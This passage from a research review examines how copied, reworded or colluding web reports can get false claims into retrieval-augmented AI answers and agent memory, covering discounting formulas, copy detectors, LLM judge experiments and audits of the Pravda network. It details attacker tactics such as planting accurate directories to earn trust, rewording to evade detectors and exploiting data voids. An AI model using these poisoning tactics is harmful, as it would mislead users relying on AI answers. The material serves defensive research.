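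Websites with very little content can also seem too reliable, because when a source has no relevant document, the model sometimes answers correctly from memory and the source gets the credit. Hwang and colleagues tested this with one reliable source and four hostile ones that had relevant documents for only a tenth of the questions. Without the checking model, RA-RAG gave the hostile sources too much weight and answered 49.0% of questions correctly. Adding the checking model raised accuracy to 53.7%, compared with 54.1% when the system was given each source's reliability. Any system that scores new, nearly empty domains would need a similar check.

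RA-RAG's estimates were also good for real sources. The researchers collected statements by two politicians from the fact-checking site PolitiFact and posts from a news account on X, then checked them using the top 20 Google News results. They estimated one politician's reliability at 0.175, when the actual share of true statements was 0.165. For the news account, they estimated 0.660 against an actual 0.738. They attribute the account's less accurate results to a lack of other coverage of recent events. They also warn that cross-checking is difficult for specialised topics, which have few references. This is a permanent problem for Pellow Valves. Another risk they identify is that a reliable source can suddenly publish falsehoods if someone hacks its account.

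### Discounts that need to know the groups

Other proposals allow for dependence between reports. In *Split the Labor*, Wu (2026) suggests having a language model read each source separately and return an answer, a reliability class, a reason and the source's provenance. A fixed formula then combines these outputs, and it can return no answer.

Wu puts sources with a common origin into a block. As Bara reports, the formula multiplies the evidence from each source in a block of m by

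1 / [1 + ρ(m − 1)],

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. This is the effective-number formula applied to each report. If five planted pages are in one block and ρ is 0.9, each counts for 0.22 of a report and all five for about 1.1. If each page is in a block of its own, they count for five. So the protection depends on an attacker's pages carrying accurate provenance, or on some other way of linking them.

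Wu derived this method but did not use it in the system that the paper evaluates, which adds up weights set by hand. A source gets a weight of 1 if it is long enough and yields a reason grounded in its text. The threshold is also 1, so one such source is enough to accept an answer. Wu did not design the system to withstand attackers, and an attacker could easily write a long page with a plausible reason for the false year.

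The paper also identifies a problem with fixed thresholds such as "accept after three reports". Suppose a claim has a 20% prior chance of being true, and each source states it 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. If two of three sources state the claim, the probability that it is true is about 0.39. If two of six do, the probability is about 0.001, because four sources that would probably have stated a true claim did not. The vote count is the same in both cases, so a fixed threshold becomes easier to meet as the system reads more sources. This problem disappears when silence carries no information, as with passages that had no reason to mention Pellow's founding year. A page that gives a different year should still count against 1947.

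Rahadi's (2026) position paper *Counting copies as evidence* also proposes discounting dependent reports. According to Liu and colleagues, the design estimates a *provenance graph*, which maps which reports derive from which. It then calculates an effective number of independent reports, measures how much copying has inflated confidence, and discounts clusters of copies when it combines answers. Liu and colleagues add that a number alone is not enough, because four facts can be paired off in different ways, and each pairing may support a different conclusion. Rahadi's aggregation also uses which reports belong to which group.

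Someone still has to find the groups. Liu and colleagues took them as given in their experiments. For web pages, copies of a single source had the same address, while sources counted as separate had to differ in domain, address and text. Five rewordings of one source on five domains would therefore count as separate sources. Wang and colleagues avoided the problem by generating their own evidence networks and labelling the origin of every piece of evidence.

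Liu and colleagues tried to recover groups of texts that made invented product claims. Each group had four texts in different styles, all based on one campaign brief. Exact matching and MinHash missed every link. A filter that compared meaning separated the related texts from the independent ones, but the researchers built both kinds from templates and consider this only a basic check. Lee and Kim found a harder trade-off with their reworded passages, because stricter filtering also linked many more honest passages.

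*Consensus Is Not Evidence* (2026) addresses a related kind of dependence, in which several searches return some of the same documents. Shao and colleagues describe its discount as

1 / (1 + λo),

where o measures how much one unit of evidence overlaps with the others and λ sets the strength of the discount. They adapted it to their own problems, in which two sources give three reports each, and set λ to 2. Each report overlaps fully with two others from its source, so o is 2 and the report counts for a fifth. The table gives the mean squared error of the resulting probabilities.

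| Correlation between one source's errors | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0.0000 | 0.0092 | 0.0209 | 0.0296 |
| Count each source's first report | 0.0447 | 0.0235 | 0.0117 | 0.0000 |
| Apply the overlap discount | 0.0418 | 0.0228 | 0.0131 | 0.0043 |

In this test, the discount did more harm than good at correlations of 0 and 0.3. It was too strong even for exact copies, because three of them together counted for only 0.6 of a report. These figures apply to the adapted rule, not the original system. But a discount based on shared documents would have little effect on planted rewordings, because they are different documents and their overlap would be zero unless the system had already linked them.

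### Earning trust before lying

Truth discovery gives more weight to sources that are often right, which attackers can exploit. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao et al., 2018) describes such an attack on crowdsourcing. Malicious workers answer honestly where lying would gain nothing. This raises their reliability scores, so their false answers carry more weight on questions where they can change the result.

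The accuracy weights from the last section show how much this can achieve. With 100 possible false values, a genuine source that is right 80% of the time multiplies the odds of its value by 400. A planted directory that is right about 99 companies in 100 multiplies them by 9,900. If two of these directories give 1947, two genuine sources give 1987 and the system detects no copying, the odds favour 1947 by

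(9,900 / 400)² ≈ 613 to 1.

The attacker no longer needs a majority. RA-RAG could be especially vulnerable because it stops after four sources. Four planted directories with higher reliability scores than the genuine websites would fill all four places, excluding every genuine website from the vote on the founding year.

An attacker can easily make planted sources accurate when the facts are public, for example by copying a hundred correct entries from a company register and having a language model write a profile around each one. A test that looks for shared mistakes then has little to detect. A few random errors would hide the connection even better, because each item on which two sources differ lowers the estimated odds of copying.

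It might help to first drop the items on which all sources agree. Li and colleagues note that this is a common option and that one research group found it improved truth discovery. It would also stop attackers from earning trust by repeating undisputed facts. However, it would leave almost no record for judging a website with only one disputed claim, and Li and colleagues warn that it can distort the reliability estimates.

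Some methods reward attackers for doing much less. In *Investment*, one of the methods that Li and colleagues describe, each source divides its weight equally among its claims. A claim's vote is

vote = (Σ w / m)^1.2,

where w is the weight of each source that makes the claim and m is the number of claims that source makes. Suppose all sources start with a weight of 1. Five planted websites that make only one claim each give 1947 a vote of 6.9. Two genuine directories with 100 entries each give 1987 a vote of 0.009. Each source then receives a share of the votes for its claims as its new weight, which raises the weight of each planted website to 1.38. If the two directories agree on every entry and no other source lists those companies, theirs falls to about 0.46. A method designed for databases of broadly similar size can therefore favour throwaway websites.

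### Evidence from outside the text

Information about the websites themselves could help because it does not depend on which year is correct. A system can use it before the first vote, when the copy test has the least evidence.

If half of all planted pairs of websites, but only one in a thousand unrelated pairs, were registered in the same week, a match would multiply the odds of copying by 500, slightly more than a shared mistake does. If all five planted domains matched, together they would count for 1.26 votes. The two genuine websites, registered years apart, would count for 1.91, so their answer, 1987, would win the first vote.

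If the attacker registers the domains weeks apart, their registration dates don't match. The same reasoning then halves the odds of copying, so the five planted pages count for 4.19 votes and 1947 wins easily. A match is strong evidence of copying, but the lack of one is little evidence against it when the attacker knows the system checks for matches. It would be safer to treat a match as grounds for more suspicion, but not to reduce suspicion when there is no match.

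The costs in this table are rough judgements rather than measurements.

| Signal | What might give planted pages away | How an attacker can avoid it | Cost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | One owner behind several websites | Hide the owner or use other people's names | Low, unless someone verifies identities |
| Registration | Domains created at about the same time | Register them gradually or buy old domains | Time, or the price of old domains |
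| Publication time | A claim that appears on many websites at once | Spread out the posts or change the dates shown | Almost nothing for displayed dates, but more for dates recorded by others |
| Agency credit | Several pages that credit the same agency | Leave out the credit | Nothing |

Common ownership would be the most direct evidence, but public registration records often omit the owner's name, partly because of privacy law. Honest websites can also share an owner, as when two newspapers in one group send separate reporters to Pellow Valves. Common ownership is therefore a reason to check for copying but doesn't prove it.

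Agency credits are most useful for detecting honest copying. If ten newspapers credit the same agency for a story, a system can group their articles without comparing the wording and look for the agency's original. But if a credit makes a story count for less, even honest publishers have a reason to leave the credit out. A false credit would be a poor choice for an attacker, since it would group all the planted pages together and anyone could check it with the agency.

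Dates are harder to fake when someone other than the publisher records them. A publisher can put any date on a page, but a web archive's copy shows that the page existed by the date of the copy, and public logs record when a website obtained its security certificate. These records cannot show who wrote a page, and many obscure pages have no archived copy. An attacker can also set up websites long before using them.

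Bara's condition that something must limit the creation of origins applies to all these signals. New domains are too easy to create. An entry in an official company register is harder to obtain, although the register can still contain errors. For a claim that is seldom urgent, such as Pellow's founding year, an operator could also count only websites that outside records show have existed for at least a year. That would make an attack slower and more expensive, but it would also exclude honest new websites, and an attacker who had bought five old domains could start immediately.

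## What happens when copied reports reach a system that decides what to store?

Copied reports can get a false claim stored even when a language model checks it first. Removing detected copies before the model sees the reports lowers the risk, but it also loses some true claims and does not address publishers who coordinate without copying. Most of the evidence comes from Metales and colleagues, who measured copying in the news, tested how four judges respond to it, and then had those judges vet a stream of true and false claims.

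### Copying in ordinary news

Copying is common even without an attack. Metales and colleagues took a random sample of 200,000 English news articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019. They used MinHash to estimate the overlap in five-word sequences between the first 2,000 characters of each article, and linked articles from different outlets if the estimate was at least 0.6. This linked 37,705 articles, or 18.9%, to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and so lacked the originals or copies of many articles.

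The linked articles formed 12,243 copy clusters. Most had only two outlets, but 4,693 (38%) had three or more, and 165 had more than ten. An agreement check that required three websites would have accepted any claim in those 4,693 clusters, even though each cluster may have had a single origin.

The researchers sorted 150 of the linked pairs by the reason for the match.

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
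|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Other licensed content, such as columns | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| One outlet republished another's article | 1 |
| False match | 27 |

All the false matches came from shared boilerplate, such as login pages and paywall notices. Ignoring lines that appear in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct links from 82% to 97%, but also removed seven real ones. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two authors labelled 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed every time on whether a pair was dependent. Since fewer than half of the 123 real matches were mainly agency stories, a system that looked only for agency credits could miss most honest copying.

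This copying also reaches the answers people get from AI assistants. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, audited 256 answers from Yuanbao, a search assistant run by the Chinese company Tencent. All had passed a correctness test, but 85 of them (33.2%) cited several web pages that traced back to the same origin and so did not provide independent support.

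Near-duplicate detection also misses much of what journalists rewrite. In *Rewrite the News*, Kuntur, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) compared 1,037 English articles from the Slovenian Press Agency with foreign agency stories in seven languages. They report reuse in 52% of the agency's English articles, but only 387 (37%) still had a match after they excluded foreign stories that arrived too late to be the source. Only 4.4% of the matches paired one sentence with one other. In nearly all the rest, a sentence matched several others, which suggests that the journalists mostly merged and summarised their sources.

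### How judges respond to copies

Metales and colleagues tested whether copies persuade a judge. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and showed each one with one-sentence reports from invented newspapers. The judges were Llama 3.2 and phi4, small open models with 3 and 14 billion parameters that the researchers ran locally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google models from 2025. They had no other evidence, and without a report they accepted at most 1% of the claims. The table shows the share of false claims that each judge accepted as true.

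| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three wordings, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies and a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three copies and a table of their origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |
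| Ten copies, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |

A judge that recognised copies would treat three of them the same as one. Neither Llama 3.2 nor phi4 came close to this. Llama accepted claims when the copies carried different outlet names, but accepted none when all three came from a single outlet. Repetition alone influenced phi4, and using different outlets increased the effect. An attacker facing either judge would therefore benefit from registering several domains, even without rewording the text.

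Rewording had a larger effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted every false claim when the three reports differed in wording, compared with 76% when they were identical. This fits Lee and Kim's finding that varied copies produce the attacker's answer more often, although Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted nearly any single report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly.

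The note stated that all the reports were reprints of one agency story and counted as one source. It had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro responded too strongly. Gemini accepted 64% of the false claims after a single report but none after three copies with the note, and it rejected the true claims too. It seems to have treated the note as a warning about the claim. A mistaken or forged note could therefore keep true news out of a knowledge base. A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance by any judge.

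When the attacker's three identical reports carried the names Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metales and colleagues suggest that the same text from three rival organisations may look suspicious.

These results measure how readily judges accept reported claims, not how well they detect false ones. The judges accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, because nothing in the reports distinguished the two. When they had knowledge of the subject, they accepted fewer claims, both true and false. With three copies, phi4 accepted 24% of claims that contradicted real facts in its existing knowledge, and 20% of claims that the experiment treated as genuine updates to such facts.

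When the researchers allowed "Unsure" as well as true or false, phi4 chose it for 68% of the false claims with one report but only 4% with three copies. The judges were therefore not just guessing for lack of a third option.

The two local judges accepted ten copies less often than three, and Metales and colleagues tested two possible reasons. To test prompt length, they hid three copies among seven unrelated reports, which made the prompt as long as one with ten copies. phi4 still accepted 93% of the claims, so length does not explain its drop. Llama's rate fell to 40%, close to its 44% for ten copies, so length or clutter may explain its drop. They also checked whether phi4's rate fell because its reasoning sometimes ran past the answer limit, which counted as a rejection. Excluding answers without a verdict raises its ten-copy rate only from 50% to 61%, still well below 90%. The cause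 remains unknown. phi4 may treat so much identical text as a warning sign, but an attacker could avoid the drop by planting only three copies.

### A stream of true and false claims

To see what such judges would let into a system, the researchers used a set-up from *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, 2026), in which a small language model, the "student", is trained on claims as they arrive. Accepted claims end up in the student's parameters rather than in a database, but the decision to accept them is the same. The student learned nearly every lie that its judge approved and very few other lies.

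That study also tried letting a trusted source override the usual checks. This worked until the researchers planted matching sources for 30% of the lies. Of every 1,000 claims the student then learned, 65 were lies, compared with 41 with a judge alone. Metales and Grabenheinrich proposed counting independent lines of reporting instead of sources, and the later study tests that idea.

The new stream contains 500 true claims and 171 lies. Half of the true claims have one independent origin, 30% have two and 20% have three. Some also have honest reprints, in numbers that match the news sample. Each lie has an original report and ten copies, either verbatim or reworded. In a separate attack, each lie has two reports from colluding publishers. The reports arrive over 30 simulated days.

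The reports are single sentences, too short for the copy detector, so the researchers simulated its decisions using rates they had measured on 200 real articles. The detector linked 92% of copies to their originals after the researchers removed the agency credit, the first line and the last 30% of each article, but it linked none of the copies that three language models had reworded. The simulation therefore gives each ordinary copy in the stream a 92% chance of detection and each reworded copy no chance.

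The table compares rules for accepting a claim. A report that the detector does not link to any other report counts as its own cluster. "One per cluster" means the judge sees only the earliest report from each cluster.

| Rule | True claims accepted | Copied lies accepted | Reworded lies accepted | Colluding lies accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three reports | 25% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Two copy clusters | 50% | 57% | 100% | 100% |
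| Llama 3.2, all reports | 28% | 56% | 64% | 28% |
| Llama 3.2, one per cluster | 24% | 35% | 64% | 28% |
| phi4, all reports | 51% | 57% | 67% | 60% |
| phi4, one per cluster | 50% | 33% | 67% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, all reports | 85% | 75% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, one per cluster | 84% | 65% | 80% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reports | 69% | 63% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, one per cluster | 67% | 47% | Not tested | Not tested |

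Requiring three reports is the worst rule against copying. Every copied lie has eleven reports and passes, while most true claims have only one or two and fail. The rule stops lies from colluding publishers only because each of those lies has two reports, so a third colluding publisher would defeat it.

Requiring two clusters fails because the attacker needs only one copy to escape detection. If the detector links each copy with probability 0.92, and its misses are unrelated, it links all ten with probability 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43. Otherwise, at least one copy looks like a second source. The chance of that is

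1 − 0.92¹⁰ ≈ 0.57,

which matches the 57% of copied lies that the rule accepted. With twenty copies the chance rises to 81%. To keep it at 5% with only ten copies, the detector would have to link 99.5% of them. Requiring three clusters would cut the attacker's chance to about 19%, because two copies would have to escape, but only a fifth of the true claims have three independent origins.

Showing a judge one report per cluster worked better than counting. It lowered acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and acceptance of true claims by at most 4.2 points. The judges most sensitive to repetition, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted about 40% fewer copied lies. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved least because it usually accepted a claim after seeing a single report.

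Many copied lies still got through, for two reasons. In over half the cases, a copy that went undetected gave the judge a second report, and sometimes the first report was enough for approval. The judges were wary of ten copies, but this did not help phi4 or Llama much, because they decided again each time the evidence changed and could approve a lie at three copies, before the rest arrived.

Using a judge sometimes left the student with a larger share of false claims than using none. If the student had accepted everything, 25% of the claims would have been false. With Llama 3.2 judging all the reports, 41% of accepted claims were false, because it rejected true claims more often than lies. Removing copies lowered the share to 33% for Llama 3.2 and from 28% to 19% for phi4.

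Repetition mattered much less after a claim had been accepted. A student trained on every copy learned 86% of the lies about invented people, while one trained on each claim once learned 83%. Storing each claim only once would therefore give a system little protection if its acceptance check still counted copies.

These averages come from only three runs with different random seeds, but ten-run repeats with Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave similar reductions in copied lies, of 23 and 9 points. The simulated detector is a bigger reason for caution than the number of runs, because the results depend on how its misses are distributed.

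### Names and numbers that survive rewording

To catch reworded copies, Metales and colleagues looked at what a rewrite usually keeps. A language model changes an article's phrasing but tends to retain its names, dates and figures, while a reporter who covers the same event separately usually adds new ones. Their *entity-novelty test* measures the share of such items in a later report r that are absent from an earlier report o:

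N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|,

where E is the set of names, dates, numbers and quotations in a report. The test links r to o as a copy if the score is below 0.4.

Suppose a planted article about Pellow Valves mentions the company, 1947, Arthur Pellow, Leeds and twelve workers. The table shows how four later reports score against it.

| Later report | Items in the report | New items | Novelty | Linked as a copy? |
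|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rewrite | Pellow Valves, 1947, Arthur Pellow, Leeds, Yorkshire | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Rewrite with three invented details | The same five, plus a street, a price and a customer | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | No |
| Honest article | Pellow Valves, 1987, Margaret Pellow, Leeds, Bradford | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | No |
| Short honest notice | Pellow Valves, 1987, Leeds | 1 of 3 | 0.33 | Yes |

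As the last row shows, the test can link two reports that contradict each other, because it compares items rather than statements. The researchers acknowledge this weakness. If a system clustered reports before sorting them by the year they gave, and kept only the earliest report from each cluster, it could discard the honest notice and keep the planted article.

The test caught 91% of machine rewrites by phi4, 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 81% of those by Llama 3.2. It wrongly linked only one of 100 pairs of articles that two of the authors had separately labelled as independent reports of the same event. But the models were instructed to keep every name and number in their rewrites, which suits this test. When phi4 also had to invent three or four details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites.

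TF-IDF, a much older technique that compares word frequencies and gives rare words more weight, was nearly as good at telling the two groups apart. Given one phi4 rewrite and one of the independent reports, both TF-IDF and the entity-novelty test ranked the rewrite as the likelier copy 98% of the time. When the researchers set each method to flag 5% of a larger comparison set, the entity-novelty test caught 91% of the rewrites and TF-IDF caught 64%. That set is less reliable, though, because about half the pairs in a sample from it were about different events.

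The test did poorly on copying by journalists, linking only 11 (17%) of 63 pairs of articles that came from the same source, such as an agency story or press release. Reporters who rework a press release often add names and figures, so their articles had a median novelty of 0.57, not far below the 0.68 of independent reports. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of these pairs but also link 5% of the independent ones. A planted campaign by human writers might therefore escape detection much more often than one by a language model.

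In the simulated stream, phi4 accepted 67% of reworded lies without the test and 41% with it. The simulation gave each copy a separate chance of getting through. If that chance is 9%, at least one of ten copies gets through 61% of the time.

Real rewrites were less varied. Metales and colleagues had phi4 rewrite each of 20 articles ten times, and the test missed 6% of the copies. At least one copy escaped for only 15% of the articles, because most of the misses came from the same few articles. If the misses had been unrelated, the figure would have been 46%. When the researchers used these patterns in the stream, phi4 accepted only 20% of the reworded lies, or 40% if the rewrites contained invented details.

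This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the attacker did not choose articles to evade the test. An attacker who could run the test in advance might choose an article whose rewrites all go undetected.

### The trial on real articles

Metales and colleagues next ran both detectors on 15,084 real news articles instead of simulating the detectors' decisions. They inserted a claim after the first line of each article. They put copied lies in real reprints, reworded lies in the phi4 rewrites, and colluding lies in pairs of independent articles about the same event. The only judges were phi4 and Llama 3.2, and the table shows the share of claims they accepted, first with all reports and then with one report per cluster.

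| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per cluster | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |
| Copied lies | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded lies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded lies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Colluding lies | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The improvement was larger than in the simulation. One reason is that a real copy can join a cluster through any copy already in it, so a rewrite that differs too much from the original may still match another rewrite. The detectors linked 98.9% of plain rewrites and 87.8% of those with invented details.

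The researchers point out that the result for verbatim copies is partly circular. They took the reprints from clusters that the same text detector had found earlier, so it was almost certain to find them again. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, but all 171 lies appeared in the same 20 sets of rewrites. The judges also read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, not the whole article. The trial is therefore good evidence about detecting copies in full-length text, but it cannot show how a judge would respond to real articles with context and conflicting details.

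When copies were removed, phi4 accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, nearly a third of the true claims it would otherwise have accepted, because it had been accepting those on the strength of honest reprints. Removing copies would stop a system that relied on Llama from accepting true claims for a bad reason, but would not give it a better reason to accept them. Even before any copies were removed, phi4 rejected almost half of the true claims.

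### Collusion and newer judges

Neither detector offered real protection against collusion, because colluding reports contain no copied text and share few names. In the trial on real articles, the detectors linked only 1% of colluding reports, all by mistake, and a rule that required two clusters accepted 99% of the colluding lies. Removing copies made Llama's results worse under this attack, because it rejected more true claims but no more lies. The false share of the claims it accepted rose from 23% to 30%.

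Better copy detection would not stop a system from storing false claims that appear in separately written reports. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on teams of six AI agents that read sources, propose claims and share a memory. One rule merged near-duplicates and stored a claim only if two groups of support remained. It never stored a claim backed only by verbatim copies, but it stored false claims backed by reworded copies in 72% of trials. With perfect information about which sources were copies, the rule stopped storing claims backed by reworded copies, whether true or false, but it still stored 95% of false claims that had two separately written reports.

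This work also gives some evidence about stronger judges, which the study of news copies lacks. When Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, served as both the agents and the judge, the system stored 47% of the false claims and 44% of the true ones. In one set of tests, the judge rejected every claim supported only by verbatim copies, so it seems to have detected obvious copying. But it was no better than phi4 at accepting true claims over false ones. The scenarios were fictional, so it could not rely on facts from its training.

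When the shared memory contained a false claim but no competing true one, a model that answered only from that memory repeated the falsehood in 97% to 99% of tests. This held for Claude Opus 5 as well as the three smaller models.

A system can send a doubtful claim to a person instead of storing or rejecting it, an option that Qi, Xu and Li (2026) added in *When Not to Write Memory*. They tested this on 120 possible memories from their own project's records, which people had labelled safe or unsafe to store. A rule that checked sources and scope stored 105, and 37% of those were unsafe. A rule that discounted support from sources that weren't independent stored only 31, one of which was unsafe, but it sent 83 of the 120 (69%) for review.

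A GPT-5.5 judge stored 72 candidates and sent 45 for review, but seven of the stored candidates were unsafe. A simpler rule sent every candidate with dependent support to a person. Its error rate was almost the same as the discounting rule's, but it sent fewer candidates for review (49%) and stored 88% of the safe memories without review, compared with 45% for the discounting rule. However, the simpler rule was given labels showing which candidates had dependent support, and an attacker's reworded pages would not come with such labels.

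## Have networks of copied websites deceived AI assistants?

Networks of copied websites have gotten false claims into AI assistants' answers, but there is little evidence that they succeeded because of the number of copies. The best-documented network appeared mainly in answers to obscure questions, which few good sources address.

Suppose a network of copied websites gives 1947 as the year Pellow Valves began trading, and an assistant that searches the web gives the same year. The copies may have outweighed genuine pages that gave 1987. The search may instead have found no genuine page with a founding year. Or the assistant may have relied on one planted page, and the other copies made no difference. The last two explanations often go together, because one page is most likely to be enough when nothing contradicts it.

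Repeating the question with only one copy in the search results would show whether the number of copies mattered, and adding a genuine page would show whether its absence mattered. Outside researchers usually can't run either test on a commercial assistant, because they can see its answer and the links it cites but not everything its search returned.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that mostly translate and republish pro-Kremlin material. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network has about 150 sites and, by the count of the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people read the sites, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports fewer than 1,000 visitors a day for one of them. According to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training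 data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), the American Sunlight Project concluded that the network's main aim was probably to influence AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

Grooming could work through the search results that an assistant reads or through the text that developers use to train its model. To investigate the second route, the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that the archive held 37 articles from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The larger figure is still a small share of the archive, which contains about two billion items in each monthly release.

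DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had memorised propaganda by giving it the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model completed a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. But DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce anything from a site run by another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. DFRLab could not test the Pravda network this way, because most of the network's articles appeared after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

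DFRLab concludes that propaganda has already compromised training data. The RT result supports this for one article, but completing an article doesn't show that a model would endorse it when a user asks about the subject. The evidence about the network's effect on search-based answers is better.

### NewsGuard's audit and the academic reply

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news websites, published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. Meduza reports that the chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers.

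A month later, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) reported a very different figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots (ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2), and 21 of 416 answers (5%) supported a false claim. They attribute such answers mainly to *data voids*, topics on which reputable information is scarce and poor sources dominate the search results.

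The two tests chose their questions differently. NewsGuard used only stories that the network had spread, and Alyukov and colleagues criticise its prompts as obscure and designed to get past the chatbots' safety filters. Of their 13 questions, five came from NewsGuard's report, three were about widely debunked claims and five were about details they had found only in Pravda stories. The researchers asked the chatbots for a yes or no, an explanation and a list of sources.

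The two groups also counted errors differently. Alyukov and colleagues counted an answer as an error only if it confirmed the false claim, and recorded separately whether it cited a Pravda site. They say NewsGuard mixed answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and did not publish its full list of prompts or its coding rules. The gap between 33% and 5% therefore doesn't measure how much chatbots improved or how far either group was wrong.

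The table shows which of the academics' questions led chatbots to cite the network. They asked each question 32 times.

| Type of question | Example | Answers | Answers that cite a Pravda site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely debunked claim | Whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine | 96 | 0 |
| Taken from NewsGuard's report | Whether a Ukrainian defence official stole $46 million | 160 | 14 (9%) |
| Detail found only in Pravda stories | Whether a Russian missile killed NATO generals in Sumy | 160 | 20 (13%) |

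Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would have produced citations for all three types. The zero in the first row is evidence that the network's millions of articles did not outweigh reputable outlets on subjects those outlets had covered. But the other two rows don't show that planting had no effect. Planted pages should do best in a data void, where they have little to compete with, as in laboratory attacks on a retrieval corpus. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, likewise describes repetition across fringe websites as a way to exploit data voids.

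The narrow questions also closely matched the wording of Pravda stories, which would have helped a search engine find those stories even if other sources existed. Because the researchers recorded only citations, their data cannot show whether a chatbot had found one Pravda page or many.

Most of the false answers may have been unrelated to the network, since only four of the 21 used a Pravda link as support. Gemini gave 14 of the 21 but never cited a Pravda site. Copilot cited the network in 28 of its 104 answers, but chatbots that cited it usually warned that the claim was unverified or linked it to disinformation. About a third of the 30 answers that cited the network without supporting its claims presented it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives the sites more credit than they deserve.

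The 416 answers are also weaker evidence than 416 independent results would be, because ChatGPT, Copilot and Grok changed their verdict only 3% to 4% of the time when asked the same question again. The study is closer to 52 separate results, one for each pairing of chatbot and question, and only three of its questions were about widely debunked claims.

Reusing published questions may have lowered the error rate too, because companies can correct answers that an audit has exposed. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) describes an informal check with the same problem, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested and linked to fact-checkers.

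### Newer falsehoods in 2026

A test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard avoided this problem by using newer claims. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. For each, the researchers wrote a neutral question ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the claim was true ("why did this happen?"). In mid-July they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, which could all search the web. They also collected search results from Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yandex, and the AI summaries that the first three often show above those results.

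NPR asked three things about each AI answer:

1. Did it begin with an accurate answer, or challenge the false premise?
2. Did it analyse the claim or its sources accurately anywhere?
3. Did it reach the right conclusion?

An answer with three yeses counted as a debunking, one with three noes as a complete failure, and any other as muddled. By this fairly strict standard, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time on average. The AI summaries did so more than half the time, but less often than the chatbots. Google's summaries mostly debunked the claims, Bing's mostly failed to, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's result is based on fewer than 15 answers, because it didn't show a summary for most of the 30 questions. Google showed one for 27.

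To compare AI answers with ordinary search, NPR counted a failure only when a response did not challenge the claim at all. A page of search results failed if its only relevant links repeated the falsehood uncritically, so one good link was enough to pass. The chatbots failed less often than the search engines, and the summaries failed more often. The chatbots' advantage probably came from how they handled what they found, since AI answers generally cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at about the same rate as search results linked to them.

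Google objected that many "failed" answers still gave useful context and links, and that such questions are rare in normal use. The second objection applies to all these audits, which measure how assistants respond to known falsehoods, not how often ordinary users receive them.

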